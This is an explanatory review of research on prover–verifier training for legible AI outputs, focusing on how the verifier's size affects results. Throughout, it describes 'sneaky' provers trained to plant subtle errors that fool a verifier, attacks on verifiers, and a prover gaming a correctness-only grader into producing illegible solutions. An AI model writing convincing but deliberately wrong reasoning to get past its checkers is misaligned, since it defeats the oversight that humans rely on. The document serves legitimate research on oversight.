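# How the verifier's size affects prover–verifier training for legible AI outputs

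## The prover–verifier game and the theory behind it

Prover–verifier training teaches a large language model to write solutions that a smaller model can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that this training worked when the smaller model had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the larger one's pretraining compute (the computation used in a model's initial training). It failed when the smaller model had only a ten-thousandth of that compute and when the two models were the same size.

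The large model is the prover, and the small one is the verifier, which reads a solution and scores how likely it is to be correct. Relative verifier size is the verifier's pretraining compute divided by the prover's. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used the small model as a stand-in for a human reader because model judgements are easier to collect in bulk than human ones, and an experimenter can set the gap in ability between two models.

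The method addresses a problem that appears when developers reward a model only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover this way on grade-school maths problems, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and an automatic grader that checked only the final answer. Accuracy rose a great deal, but the solutions grew longer because the model began solving each question in several ways. Late in training, they became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right number. Human raters with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones, making nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The damage was worst on questions the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to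 check the work.

A similar side effect later appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists poor readability and language mixing among the model's faults. For the successor model, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues wanted the training itself to produce legibility, without such examples.

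### Completeness and soundness

In this work, legibility is how well a reader can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The reader may be a model or a person, but the theory covers only models. The theory borrows two conditions from the study of interactive proofs in complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trustworthy verifier.

Write x for a problem and z for a proposed solution. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if the final answer in z matches the known answer and 0 if it does not, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. The helpful prover h tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. The sneaky prover s tries to write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. The two conditions are then:

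- **Completeness:** for every x, correct(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every x and every prover s from the same model family as h, if correct(x, s(x)) = 0 then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

So the helpful prover's answer is always correct and the verifier always accepts it, while no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong answer. Correctness depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct.

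Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this version of completeness conflates correctness with checkability. A model can get some problems wrong and still give perfectly checkable proofs on the others. Their version requires only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct.

No neural network meets either condition exactly, and Kirchner and colleagues did not expect one to. In their experiments, they looked for a helpful prover whose solutions are usually correct and usually accepted, and a verifier that rarely accepts wrong solutions from an attacker with limited training.

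### The game and its equilibrium

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of reaching these conditions by having two neural networks play a game. In this version, the verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover argues for "yes" whatever the truth is.

The order of play affects whether the game leads to a good checking protocol. If the prover has to commit to a strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information, since the verifier will use anything informative against it. If the verifier sees the particular question before choosing its strategy, it can output the answer without ever acquiring a rule for checking. If both commit at the same time, a good checking protocol is stable, but so is an arrangement in which the verifier ignores the prover. Anil and colleagues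 proved that when the verifier commits first and the question comes afterwards, the stable outcomes are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

The relevant notion of stability is the Stackelberg equilibrium. One player commits to a strategy first, taking into account that the other will choose its best reply. At equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy.

Anil and colleagues tried the game on toy tasks. In one, the verifier had to name the colour of a small plus sign hidden in a 10 × 10 image, but could look at only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to show it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier's precision (the share of its "yes" answers that were right) stayed at 1.0. Under the same attack, precision fell to zero for a verifier that had trained alongside an always-cooperative prover.

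Kirchner and colleagues carried the game over from yes-or-no questions to whole written solutions and gave the prover its two roles. The verifier's payoff is

R_V = −½ E[ l(v(x, h(x)), correct(x, h(x))) ] − ½ E[ l(v(x, s(x)), correct(x, s(x))) ]

where E is the average over problems and l is a loss that is zero only when the score matches the truth. The prover's payoff is

R_P = ½ E[ r(v(x, h(x)), correct(x, h(x))) ] + ½ E[ r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − correct(x, s(x))) ]

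The second argument of r is 1 when the solution fits the prover's role, meaning it is correct for the helpful prover or incorrect for the sneaky one. Any solution that fits the role must receive a higher reward than any that does not, and among those that fit, the reward must increase with the verifier's score.

By their Theorem 1, if provers can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, then a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium (v\*, h\*, s\*) exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold for v\* and h\*.

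One direction of the proof is short. Suppose both conditions hold, and let the sneaky prover write an arbitrary wrong solution to each problem. The verifier's loss is zero, and the helpful prover receives the highest possible reward, r(1, 1). The sneaky prover receives r(0, 1), but the verifier would also give any other wrong solution a score of 0, and a correct solution would earn less because it does not fit the sneaky role. No player can do better by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

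The proof of the other direction is by contradiction and starts from an equilibrium where the verifier's loss is zero. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could increase its reward by switching to a correct solution. If it got the problem right and the verifier rejected the solution, the verifier's loss would be above zero. And if any wrong solution scored above zero, the sneaky prover would gain by switching to it.

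### Where size enters the theory

The theorem does not include the verifier's size. It also idealises the prover by allowing every deterministic mapping, so "the same model family" covers every wrong solution that anyone could write, and the verifier has to reject them all. Real language models produce their outputs partly at random and can represent only some mappings. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they have no formal guarantee of finding an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks.

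Kirchner and colleagues' proof depends implicitly on the verifier's size, because it takes for granted that the verifier's loss is zero. Kim and Lee, who prove a related theorem in much the same way, justify this step by noting that a perfect classifier would have zero loss. Some mathematical function does classify every solution perfectly, but a network of a given size may not be able to compute it, or even a simpler function that would suffice. Anil and colleagues explicitly assume that the verifier has a complete and sound strategy available. Without that assumption, an equilibrium may still exist where the verifier's lowest achievable loss is above zero, but completeness or soundness will fail there.

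Under the theory, training could therefore fail if the verifier is too small. The theory gives no reason to expect failure with a large verifier, because extra capacity can only add to the verifier's available strategies.

Anil and colleagues suggested shrinking the verifier's network as a practical way to limit it, though they acknowledged that the right limit could be hard to find on toy problems. They expected this difficulty to disappear on problems with large search spaces, where a network too weak to find a solution can still check one. This is less clear for grade-school maths, where checking the arithmetic is close to doing it.

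Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found a further limit in the Anil et al. protocol, which they note Kirchner and colleagues also used. The match between equilibria and valid protocols depends on a verifier that never accepts a false claim. Interactive proofs normally tolerate some error, and count as valid if the rates of wrongly rejecting true claims and wrongly accepting false ones add up to less than one. Hammond and Adam-Day built a four-input example in which a randomising verifier accepts every true claim and accepts false ones at most five times in eight. This system is valid but is not an equilibrium, and the game's actual equilibrium is not valid. The example uses Anil and colleagues' payoffs, not the helpful-and-sneaky ones, so Theorem 1 still holds as stated. But trained verifiers make errors, so the theorem is better read as a motivation for the training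 than as a guarantee about its results.

People are even further from the ideal. Classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may misjudge even a check laid out in advance. The theorem doesn't imply that solutions legible to a small model will be legible to people, so only an experiment could show whether they are.

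### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues call their procedure checkability training, referred to below as legibility training. They took a standard set of grade-school maths problems with known answers, added synthetic problems, and split the combined set randomly in half. They trained the verifier on one half and the prover on the other.

Each round starts by training the verifier to score correct solutions to a problem higher than incorrect ones. For a problem x with a correct solution z₁ and an incorrect solution z₂, training maximises log σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)), where V is the verifier's raw score, which can be any number, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A second term keeps the scores centred near zero. In the first round, all the solutions come from the starting prover, whose natural mistakes supply the incorrect ones. In later rounds,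 some solutions come from the provers of earlier rounds, balanced between correct and incorrect.

Then the verifier stays fixed and the prover trains by reinforcement learning. A single network plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, depending on a written instruction. The sneaky instruction is to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out.

The main reward is the Signed Relative Convincingness reward. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, the verifier scores them, and the batch average is subtracted from each score. A solution at or below average earns −1, whatever its answer. A solution above average earns its centred score if it fits the role, and minus that score if it does not. Here is an invented batch of four solutions with an average score of 0.5:

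| Final answer | Verifier score | Centred score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Incorrect | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover earns less for the third solution, which is correct, than for the second, which is wrong but convincing. This breaks the theorem's requirement that a solution fitting the role always earn more than one that does not. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincingness ahead of correctness because training went better that way. An alternative reward closer to the theory gave worse results, and the sneaky prover did not consistently need longer to succeed in later rounds.

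They attribute this to the two roles drifting into different styles, which lets a verifier do well in training by recognising the style without checking any maths. To test this, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a given solution. It could tell the roles apart throughout under the alternative reward. Under the main reward, it was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance by the last.

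Within a round, both roles become steadily more convincing to the verifier, until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Those wrong solutions are added to the verifier's training data for the next round, and the same errors no longer fool it. OpenAI's published samples illustrate how the sneaky prover's errors then change. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round one, the sneaky prover correctly finds that Shawna is 9, then multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. By round three, it gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15, then reasons correctly from there to a wrong answer of 75.

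Both models restart from their original weights each round, and the amount of verifier training stays constant. Only the mix of solutions in the verifier's training data changes, so if later verifiers are harder to fool, that data must be the reason.

### The main result, at a relative size of 10⁻³

For the main run, Kirchner and colleagues used two models from the GPT-4 family, with the verifier pretrained on a thousandth of the prover's compute. Both had been lightly fine-tuned on maths text, including human-written derivations. The helpful prover's accuracy rose over the rounds, and the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

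To test whether people benefited, the researchers gave solutions to 75 raters, who had 45 seconds to judge each one without a calculator or scratch paper. The solutions came from the helpful prover at the end of each round, the starting model, and the correctness-only prover at 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. Each rater saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions, worked for at most four hours, and received no feedback. The researchers excluded four raters whose judgements were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, which left 15,983 judgements.

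Over successive rounds, raters judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and reached correct labels faster. By the end, the prover's solutions were about as legible to people as the starting model's, and the prover was substantially more accurate than that model. According to OpenAI, the accuracy gain was about half that from training for correctness alone.

This is decent evidence that legibility to a small model can carry over to people, on easy maths and under time pressure. The time limit may explain part of the difference from correctness-only training, since those solutions had grown long and raters were warned that they might not be able to read everything. The sample also excludes problems on which a prover's solutions were all correct or all incorrect, around a third of them in each round. The remaining problems are ones the prover sometimes gets wrong, and people had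 already struggled most with problems like these in the correctness-only baseline. The study covers only one verifier size, and the only human judgements at another size come from a small pilot with known flaws.

Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy given up to make outputs more legible. For the idea, they cite co-author Jan Leike's 2022 blog post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which defines a performance tax as the capability a model loses through alignment, compared with an unaligned baseline. Kim and Lee give final accuracies of 60% for legibility training and 80% for correctness-only training, a tax of 20 percentage points. If legibility training achieved half the accuracy gain of correctness-only training, the starting model was right about 40% of the time.

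Kirchner and colleagues suspect that their measurement overstates the tax. The prover had to work out the answer and present it legibly in the same text, and a separate translator model might be able to make the text legible with little or no loss of accuracy. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training early, when the model was less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

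## What happened when the verifier's size was changed

Kirchner and colleagues kept the same prover and repeated legibility training with smaller and larger verifiers. The table gives the results under the main reward. A relative size of 10⁻¹·⁸ means the verifier is about a sixtieth the size of the prover, and 10⁰ means they are the same size.

| Relative verifier size | Result of training | Human judgements of the helpful prover's solutions |
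|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | Unstable, with a weak and illegible prover | None |
| 10⁻³ | More accurate prover, more robust verifier | Main study, 75 raters |
| Above 10⁻³, up to 10⁻¹·⁸ | Similar to 10⁻³ | None |
| 10⁰ | Accurate but illegible prover, verifier no more robust in later rounds | Pilot study, 10 raters |

"Similar" here means that the training curves had much the same shape. For each verifier size, the researchers tracked how often the helpful and sneaky provers were correct as each round progressed. They did not check whether people find solutions written for a verifier at 10⁻² or 10⁻¹·⁸ as legible as those written for one at 10⁻³.

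### The very small verifier

The researchers published one solution from the 10⁻⁴ run, a first-round answer to the problem about Shawna's father (the correct answer is 45). It begins with several sentences announcing useful concepts and notation that never appear. The prover then switches from ages to dollars, multiplies 3 by 5 to get 190, adds 300 and 190 to get 385, and gives 385 dollars as the answer.

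OpenAI published solutions to the same problem from a run in which the prover and verifier differed by about three orders of magnitude, and these solutions look very different. The starting model's solution is two lines, 3 × 3 = 9 and 9 × 5 = 45. After one round of training, the prover restates Aliya's age, then quotes the relevant relationship before each multiplication. After five rounds, it takes the same steps in slightly shorter sentences. All three solutions reach 45.

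This comparison is slightly biased against the small verifier, because OpenAI's three solutions are honest attempts, whereas the caption of the 10⁻⁴ sample does not give the prover's role. Sneaky solutions from the first round at 10⁻³ could also be bad. In one, about three exams that take three hours in total, the prover adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts to get 33, but the solution still follows the structure of the problem. The accuracy measurements are better evidence than any single sample, and they also show a weak prover at 10⁻⁴.

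### The equal-sized verifier

When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to follow. The verifier did not become harder to fool in later rounds. Training for correctness alone had also produced high accuracy and poor legibility.

The human evidence at this size is weak. It comes from a pilot study with ten raters, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed because the order of the solutions could have let learning or fatigue affect the results. For the main study, they randomised which solutions each rater saw. The caption for the sample solution from the equal-sized run confusingly attributes it to "a very small verifier", presumably a copying error from the 10⁻⁴ figure.

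Raters in the pilot also judged the sneaky prover's solutions. They labelled a fairly high share correctly, but this share fell over the rounds. That fits a separate check in which GPT-4 scored small portions of the wrong solutions. The worst portion of each solution stayed clearly flawed throughout training, while the average portion became more valid, so the errors became more isolated.

Kirchner and colleagues report no verifier between 10⁻¹·⁸ and 10⁰ times the prover's compute under the main reward, so training might begin to fail anywhere in that 63-fold range. Any claim that verifiers "near" the prover's size fail is therefore based on one result, from a verifier the same size as the prover. The lower limit is known more precisely, to between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ times the prover's compute.

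### Tuning and round length

Both failures may partly reflect how the researchers tuned the training. They mainly adjusted the mix of solutions from earlier rounds in the verifier's training data. They chose this mix by checking whether robustness rose over the rounds at 10⁻³, then used it at every other size. This gave the 10⁻³ run an advantage on robustness, one of the outcomes that later distinguished successful runs from failed ones.

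The same mix also worked at 10⁻¹·⁸, where the verifier had about 16 times as much compute as at the tuned size, so training does not seem very sensitive to the mix when the verifier is larger. But the 10⁻⁴ verifier failed with only ten times less compute than the tuned size, and a different mix might have made it work. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that poor settings could explain the failures at both ends, though they suspect there are real reasons too.

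The rounds also differed in length. In the main run, each round ended once the sneaky prover had learned to fool the verifier, but at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁰, each round lasted a fixed 8,000 steps. Long training could have harmed legibility by itself, as it did when the researchers rewarded only correctness. Training length probably isn't the main cause, because some runs in the working range also lasted 8,000 steps, and the researchers saw no qualitative difference between rounds with and without early stopping.

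### What the ratios mean in parameters

A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute does not necessarily have a thousandth of its parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), because compute also depends on the amount of training text. Pretraining compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word pieces, in that text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find how best to divide a given amount of compute between N and D. They found that both should grow at about the same rate as compute increases. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other researchers have reproduced this result.

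If N and D grow together, compute grows as the square of the parameter count, and so

N_verifier / N_prover ≈ √(C_verifier / C_prover)

where C is pretraining compute. A verifier at 10⁻³ would then have about 1/32 of the prover's parameters. The ratio would be 1/100 at 10⁻⁴ and about 1/8 at 10⁻¹·⁸. The lowest of the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated is 0.46 instead of 0.5, which would make the 10⁻³ verifier about 1/24 of the prover's size.

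If the prover had 70 billion parameters, a verifier trained with 10⁻³ as much compute would have about 2.2 billion under the square-root rule, which says that parameter count grows with the square root of training compute. If both models were trained on the same amount of text, the parameter ratio would equal the compute ratio, and the verifier would have only 70 million parameters. These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published the models' sizes and may not have followed the square-root rule.

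### Attacks on verifiers of different sizes

The sneaky prover became less able to fool the verifier over time, but this could have been because it shared weights with the helpful prover rather than because the verifier improved. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers solely to attack verifiers from each of five rounds.

These attackers received three different rewards: the main reward, the alternative reward that puts correctness ahead of convincingness, and the verifier's score alone. Under the main and alternative rewards, an attack succeeded when 95% of the attacker's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Under the verifier's score alone, an attack succeeded when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

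Larger verifiers were harder to fool. At a verifier size of 10⁻², no attack on a verifier from after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. At 10⁻³, attackers trained on the main reward or on the score alone kept finding exploits until the fifth round.

On robustness alone, 10⁻² looks like a better choice than 10⁻³, the size used in the main human study. But the researchers acknowledge that these attacks are far from a complete test. They did not try other common attacks, such as those that use direct access to the verifier's weights. They also did not test whether the more robust verifier led to solutions that people could check more easily.

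### Rewarding only convincingness

The researchers also tried a simpler form of training, which they call iterative goodharting. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. In this version, the prover has no helpful or sneaky role and its reward is just the verifier's score, so Theorem 1 does not cover it.

At first, the prover can raise its score by solving more problems correctly. Eventually, it finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, and its accuracy collapses. The researchers stopped each round when accuracy on the training problems fell below 20%. They then collected equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from throughout the round and added them to the verifier's training data for the next round.

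The verifiers in this training ranged from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁰ times the prover's size. The collapse generally took longer to appear in later rounds, although the 10⁻³ verifier sometimes got worse. Up to 10⁻², larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer exploit them within 8,000 steps. Verifiers between 3 × 10⁻³ and 10⁻² gained the most from the repeated rounds, while those at 10⁻³ or below and the one equal in size to the prover gained less.

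So the best size depends on the reward. A verifier at 10⁻³ worked well under the main reward but gained relatively little here.

Gains against one kind of attack did not always carry over to others. When the researchers attacked the goodharting-trained verifiers using the main and alternative rewards, at 10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻³, robustness rose in some cases but not all. They also took equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to a problem and checked whether the one the verifier scored highest was correct. At 3 × 10⁻³, the verifier improved on this test over the rounds.

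In the flawed pilot, raters' accuracy did not differ significantly between solutions from three rounds of iterative goodharting with a verifier size of about 10⁻³. The pilot was small and could easily have missed a modest improvement, and it did not cover the sizes at which the verifier gained most. Still, a verifier size that works under the main reward is not enough to make solutions more legible to people, and the prover's reward also matters.

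### Why a very small verifier might fail

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check solutions at all, a failure the theory allows for. A verifier that can't follow the arithmetic can only reward features that tend to accompany good solutions, such as a careful tone or mathematical vocabulary, so the prover learns to produce those features. The repeated promises to define concepts in the 10⁻⁴ sample look like the result of this, although one sample can't establish it.

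It seems likely that the smallest verifier could learn to reject some bad solutions but gave too poor a signal to guide the prover under the main reward. Under iterative goodharting, the number of steps needed to exploit the verifier generally rose over the rounds across the whole range of sizes, including 10⁻⁴. This should not have happened at that size if the verifier could learn nothing useful about the solutions.

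A more direct test would measure how well the 10⁻⁴ verifier separates the starting prover's right solutions from its wrong ones, before any prover has trained against it. If the verifier does no better than chance, changing the training mix is unlikely to help. If it does reasonably well, the instability must come from something that happens later.

### Why an equal-sized verifier might fail

For the equal-sized verifier, the researchers suggest that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. The sneaky prover could then keep finding new errors as fast as the verifier learned to reject the old ones. They cite *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), who trained strong student models on labels from weaker supervisor models and measured how often the students copied the supervisors' mistakes. Larger students consistently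 copied these mistakes less often than smaller ones, even though training rewarded them for matching the labels.

This supports one part of the explanation, that a model much larger than its supervisor may have trouble learning the supervisor's errors. But the sneaky prover searches for errors instead of copying them from a fixed set of labels. It can try many solutions and repeat those that score well with the verifier, without having to predict the verifier's mistakes in advance. A large gap in size therefore offers less protection than the imitation results might suggest.

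The imitation results are also mixed. When the gap was large, Burns and colleagues found that the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it overfitted to the weak labels. They also warn that future models may easily imitate human errors because those models will have learned so much about what people think and say. The LessWrong post *weak to strong generalization* argues that as the gap keeps growing, the stronger model should eventually learn to mimic the weaker one, given enough training data. If so, a large gap could make a verifier's mistakes easy to reproduce, just as similarity can.

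The attack results count against a simple version of the similarity explanation. A verifier at 10⁻² is closer to the prover in size than one at 10⁻³, but it was harder to fool. Over that range, the benefit of a more capable verifier must have outweighed any harm from similarity. The balance could reverse at larger sizes, but no sizes between 10⁻¹·⁸ and 10⁰ were tested, so whether or where it does is unknown.

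Alternatively, an equal-sized verifier may not need the prover's explanation. Anil and colleagues designed the original game for a prover more powerful than its verifier, so that the verifier could benefit from the prover's message. On grade-school maths, an equal-sized verifier may be able to work out many answers by itself and judge a solution largely by its final number. The prover's reward would then resemble the one in correctness-only training and would do little to encourage clear writing.

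This would explain why the two kinds of training produced such similar provers, both accurate but illegible. It is also consistent with the verifier's failure to become more robust. Two models of the same size and family probably make many of the same mistakes, so the prover could offer a wrong answer that the verifier would have reached anyway. Researchers could test this by changing only the final answer in some solutions and damaging only the reasoning in others. A verifier that checks just the answer would respond to the first change but much less to the second.

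### Relative and absolute size

The proposed reasons for failure involve both the verifier's absolute size and its size relative to the prover. A verifier may be unable to check grade-school maths at all, which depends on its own ability and the difficulty of the problems. It may also make the same mistakes as the prover, which depends on how the two models compare. Kirchner and colleagues varied only the verifier, so its absolute and relative size changed together, and their results cannot separate the two effects.

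The 10⁻⁴ verifier may have failed because it was too weak for the problems or because the gap between it and the prover was too wide. Repeating the experiment with a prover that has ten times as much compute could help distinguish these explanations. The verifier that worked at 10⁻³ of the original prover's compute would then be at 10⁻⁴, and it should still work if the problem was weakness but fail if the problem was the gap. The range from a thousandth to a sixtieth also describes only one prover on one set of easy problems, so it may shift with a stronger prover or harder maths.

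## Later evidence from other models

Nobody appears to have repeated Kirchner and colleagues' comparison of verifier sizes, with the same models or with others. Later researchers have instead changed the training method, or measured how well existing models without legibility training check each other's answers.

### A separate translator

Kim and Lee built the kind of translator that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested as a way around the legibility tax. They first trained a solver for correctness alone, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them, while keeping the final answer. A sneaky version of the translator received the correct answer and tried to write a convincing solution that ended in a different one. In theory, the equilibria of this game are exactly the cases where the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts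 the translator's solutions only when they are correct.

For the solver and translator, Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 7 billion parameters. The verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, with 1.5 billion. They measured accuracy on 1,024 grade-school maths problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
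| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy. The original game reduced it by almost 35 percentage points, compared with 20 in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. But Kim and Lee's prover had to write its final solution straight away, whereas the translator could work from a full draft by the solver. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference may be another main cause of the loss of accuracy. They also changed the original game's reward, training algorithm and verifier loss, and stopped it after four rounds, so 22.3% is a poor guide to how the original method would perform on these models.

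High accuracy after translation doesn't show that the solutions became easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test any human readers, and their evidence on legibility is a set of sample solutions. In one problem, people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the solution must give the total (168). After eight rounds, the translator gives yesterday's number as 42, calculates today's as 3 × 42 = 126, and answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126. To tell the two apart, a reader has to notice the missing addition and do it. A verifier that can add 42 and 126 doesn't need that step written out, so its scores may do little to reward the translator for including it.

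The reward also mishandles the solver's mistakes. When the solver is wrong, the translator must pass on the wrong answer, and ideally the verifier would reject it. The translator gets a reward of −2 if its version of the wrong solution scores at or below the batch average, and minus its normalised score if it scores above average. With four solutions in a batch, the normalised score can't exceed √3, or about 1.73, so even the most convincing version of a wrong answer gets a higher reward than an unconvincing one. The reward therefore doesn't train the translator to expose the solver's errors, and the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems.

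### How large the gap was

Kim and Lee's verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, but they do not report the models' pretraining compute. If both models had trained on equal amounts of text, the relative verifier size would also be about a fifth. Kirchner and colleagues did not test relative sizes between a sixtieth and one under their main reward. For the relative size to be as low as a sixtieth, the verifier would need to have trained on only a thirteenth as much text as the prover. That seems unlikely because the verifier is the newer model, so the gap in compute was probably not large. The verifier may even have been better at maths than the untrained prover, which solved fewer than one problem in ten.

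In Kim and Lee's version of the original game, the verifier became harder to fool. By the fourth round, the sneaky prover could not make its wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's solutions, even after eight passes through the training problems. Kirchner and colleagues' equal-sized verifier had not improved in this way. Kim and Lee's result suggests that verifiers somewhat larger than a sixtieth of the prover's size can still become more robust, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one run with models from different families.

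Kim and Lee also tried a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters and found "limited qualitative improvements in legibility". If the models had trained on equal amounts of text, this verifier would have been about a fourteenth of the prover's size, closer to the range that worked in the original experiment. The limited improvement would then suggest that the verifier itself lacked ability, though a brief preliminary trial is not enough to establish this.

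*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced a training method that rewards a model partly for reasoning that a second model, the receiver, can pick up midway and continue. Changing the receiver roughly tested how the reader's ability affects training. On competition maths problems, stronger receivers tended to improve the trained model's majority-vote accuracy over many attempts. Even the smallest receiver, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave better results than training for correctness alone. But the receiver never had to reject a wrong solution, and the experiment measured the trained model's accuracy, not how well anyone could check its work.

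### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

The remaining studies use existing models without training them further. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions to problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Fourteen were open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The checker was given the problem and a proposed solution, but not the known answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

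Checkers caught fewer errors when the solutions came from stronger models. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Zhou and colleagues compared the models on problems that each had got wrong at least once, so problem difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap. They found that weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious slips, while stronger models tended to make a mistake early and reason consistently from it. The sneaky prover's errors had changed in a similar way during legibility training.

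Here the checker stayed the same and only the prover changed, a comparison the original experiment did not include. A model that can check one prover's work may therefore be inadequate for checking a more capable prover's work, even on the same problems.

More capable checkers did better on average. Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected. Across all problems, it rose almost in a straight line with the checker's own ability to solve them, but the pattern depended on difficulty:

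- On hard maths problems, which the models solved 10–30% of the time, accuracy levelled off at around 65%. Guessing would give 50%.
- On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose steadily with the checker's ability.
- On easy problems, it rose most sharply once the checker could solve about 90% of them.

The checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the one they were checking. In 39% of their wrongful rejections on hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake. This is one reason a weak solver can be a poor checker.

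### The same pair of models on two tests

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) let the verifier question the prover. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier can accept the argument, reject it or challenge its weakest claim, usually for up to 12 turns. Sedoc and colleagues compared the accuracy of answers the verifier accepted without any revision with the accuracy of the rest. If the first group is much more accurate, acceptance is a useful sign of a correct answer.

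With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, the gap was 32.0 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test covering many academic fields, the gap was −7.1 points, so the answers that Haiku accepted were less accurate than the others.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a later paper by the same three researchers, gives the gap on GPQA as 42.4 points, with a 95% interval from 31.0 to 53.5. The two papers' estimates differ, but both are well above zero. For Humanity's Last Exam, the interval runs from −13.9 to +0.1, so Haiku may have been no better than chance there, and it isn't clear that its verdicts were actively misleading.

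The later paper also reports how often Haiku accepted the prover's first answer without change:

| Test | Correct first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 66.9% | 14.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.0% | 32.1% |

Both tests used the same two models, so their relative size can't explain the difference. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku knew too little about the harder questions to challenge the answers usefully, and tended to accept what it could not evaluate. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 checked by Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a gap of 27.9 points on the same questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This is consistent with the verifier needing a minimum level of competence that depends on the task, although the stronger pair also had a different prover.

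In another comparison, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover on GPQA, replacing the small Flash-Lite verifier with GPT-5.5-pro widened the accuracy gap between accepted answers and the others from 6.6 to 17.3 points. This doesn't isolate the effect of the verifier's strength, because the new verifier also came from a different family and the prover could make up to six attempts instead of one. Accepted answers were 97.3% accurate with both verifiers, so the gap grew because the accuracy of the other answers fell from 90.7% to 80.0%. The extra attempts could produce this effect by themselves, since an answer that fails six times is more likely to be wrong than one that fails once. The original gap was also uncertain, with an interval from −0.1 to +13.7 points.

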